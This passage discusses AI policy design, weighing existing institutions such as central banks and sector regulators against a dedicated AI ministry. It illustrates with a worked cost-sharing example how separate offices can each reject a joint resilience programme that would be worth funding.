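Familiar groups let a government use institutions that already exist. A central bank already employs market experts and can legally require banks to provide information, so it can start work the same week a minister labels a threat "economic". A new AI agency might need years to hire people and obtain similar powers. Familiar labels also help people complain to the right place. A customer who has lost money to a voice-cloning scam is more likely to know about the bank's regulator than about an office for AI misuse.

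Existing institutions can address AI without treating it as an ordinary problem. The Financial Stability Board, for example, warned about frontier models in its usual letters to finance ministers.

The main drawback is that separate offices can each reject a measure that would be worth funding jointly. Suppose a programme to help essential services run without AI would cost $6 million and prevent $2.5 million of expected losses in each of four areas: defence, finance, infrastructure and public information. Each office would reject the programme because it costs more than it would save in that office's own area, and nobody would weigh the total benefit of $10 million against the cost.

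This problem is especially likely with the kind of preparation that Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé favour. Backups, trained staff and second suppliers help against many threats, so they may not be the top priority for any of them.

A single AI ministry could approve the programme, but it would have trouble with other work because it would have to understand banks, hospitals, elections and power stations, or ask the existing offices for help. It might also be given every problem that involved AI, including ordinary fraud that the police could handle better. For a joint measure like this one, a finance ministry could get the same benefit by asking the four offices to submit one proposal and share the cost, which all four would have a reason to accept at $1.5 million each.
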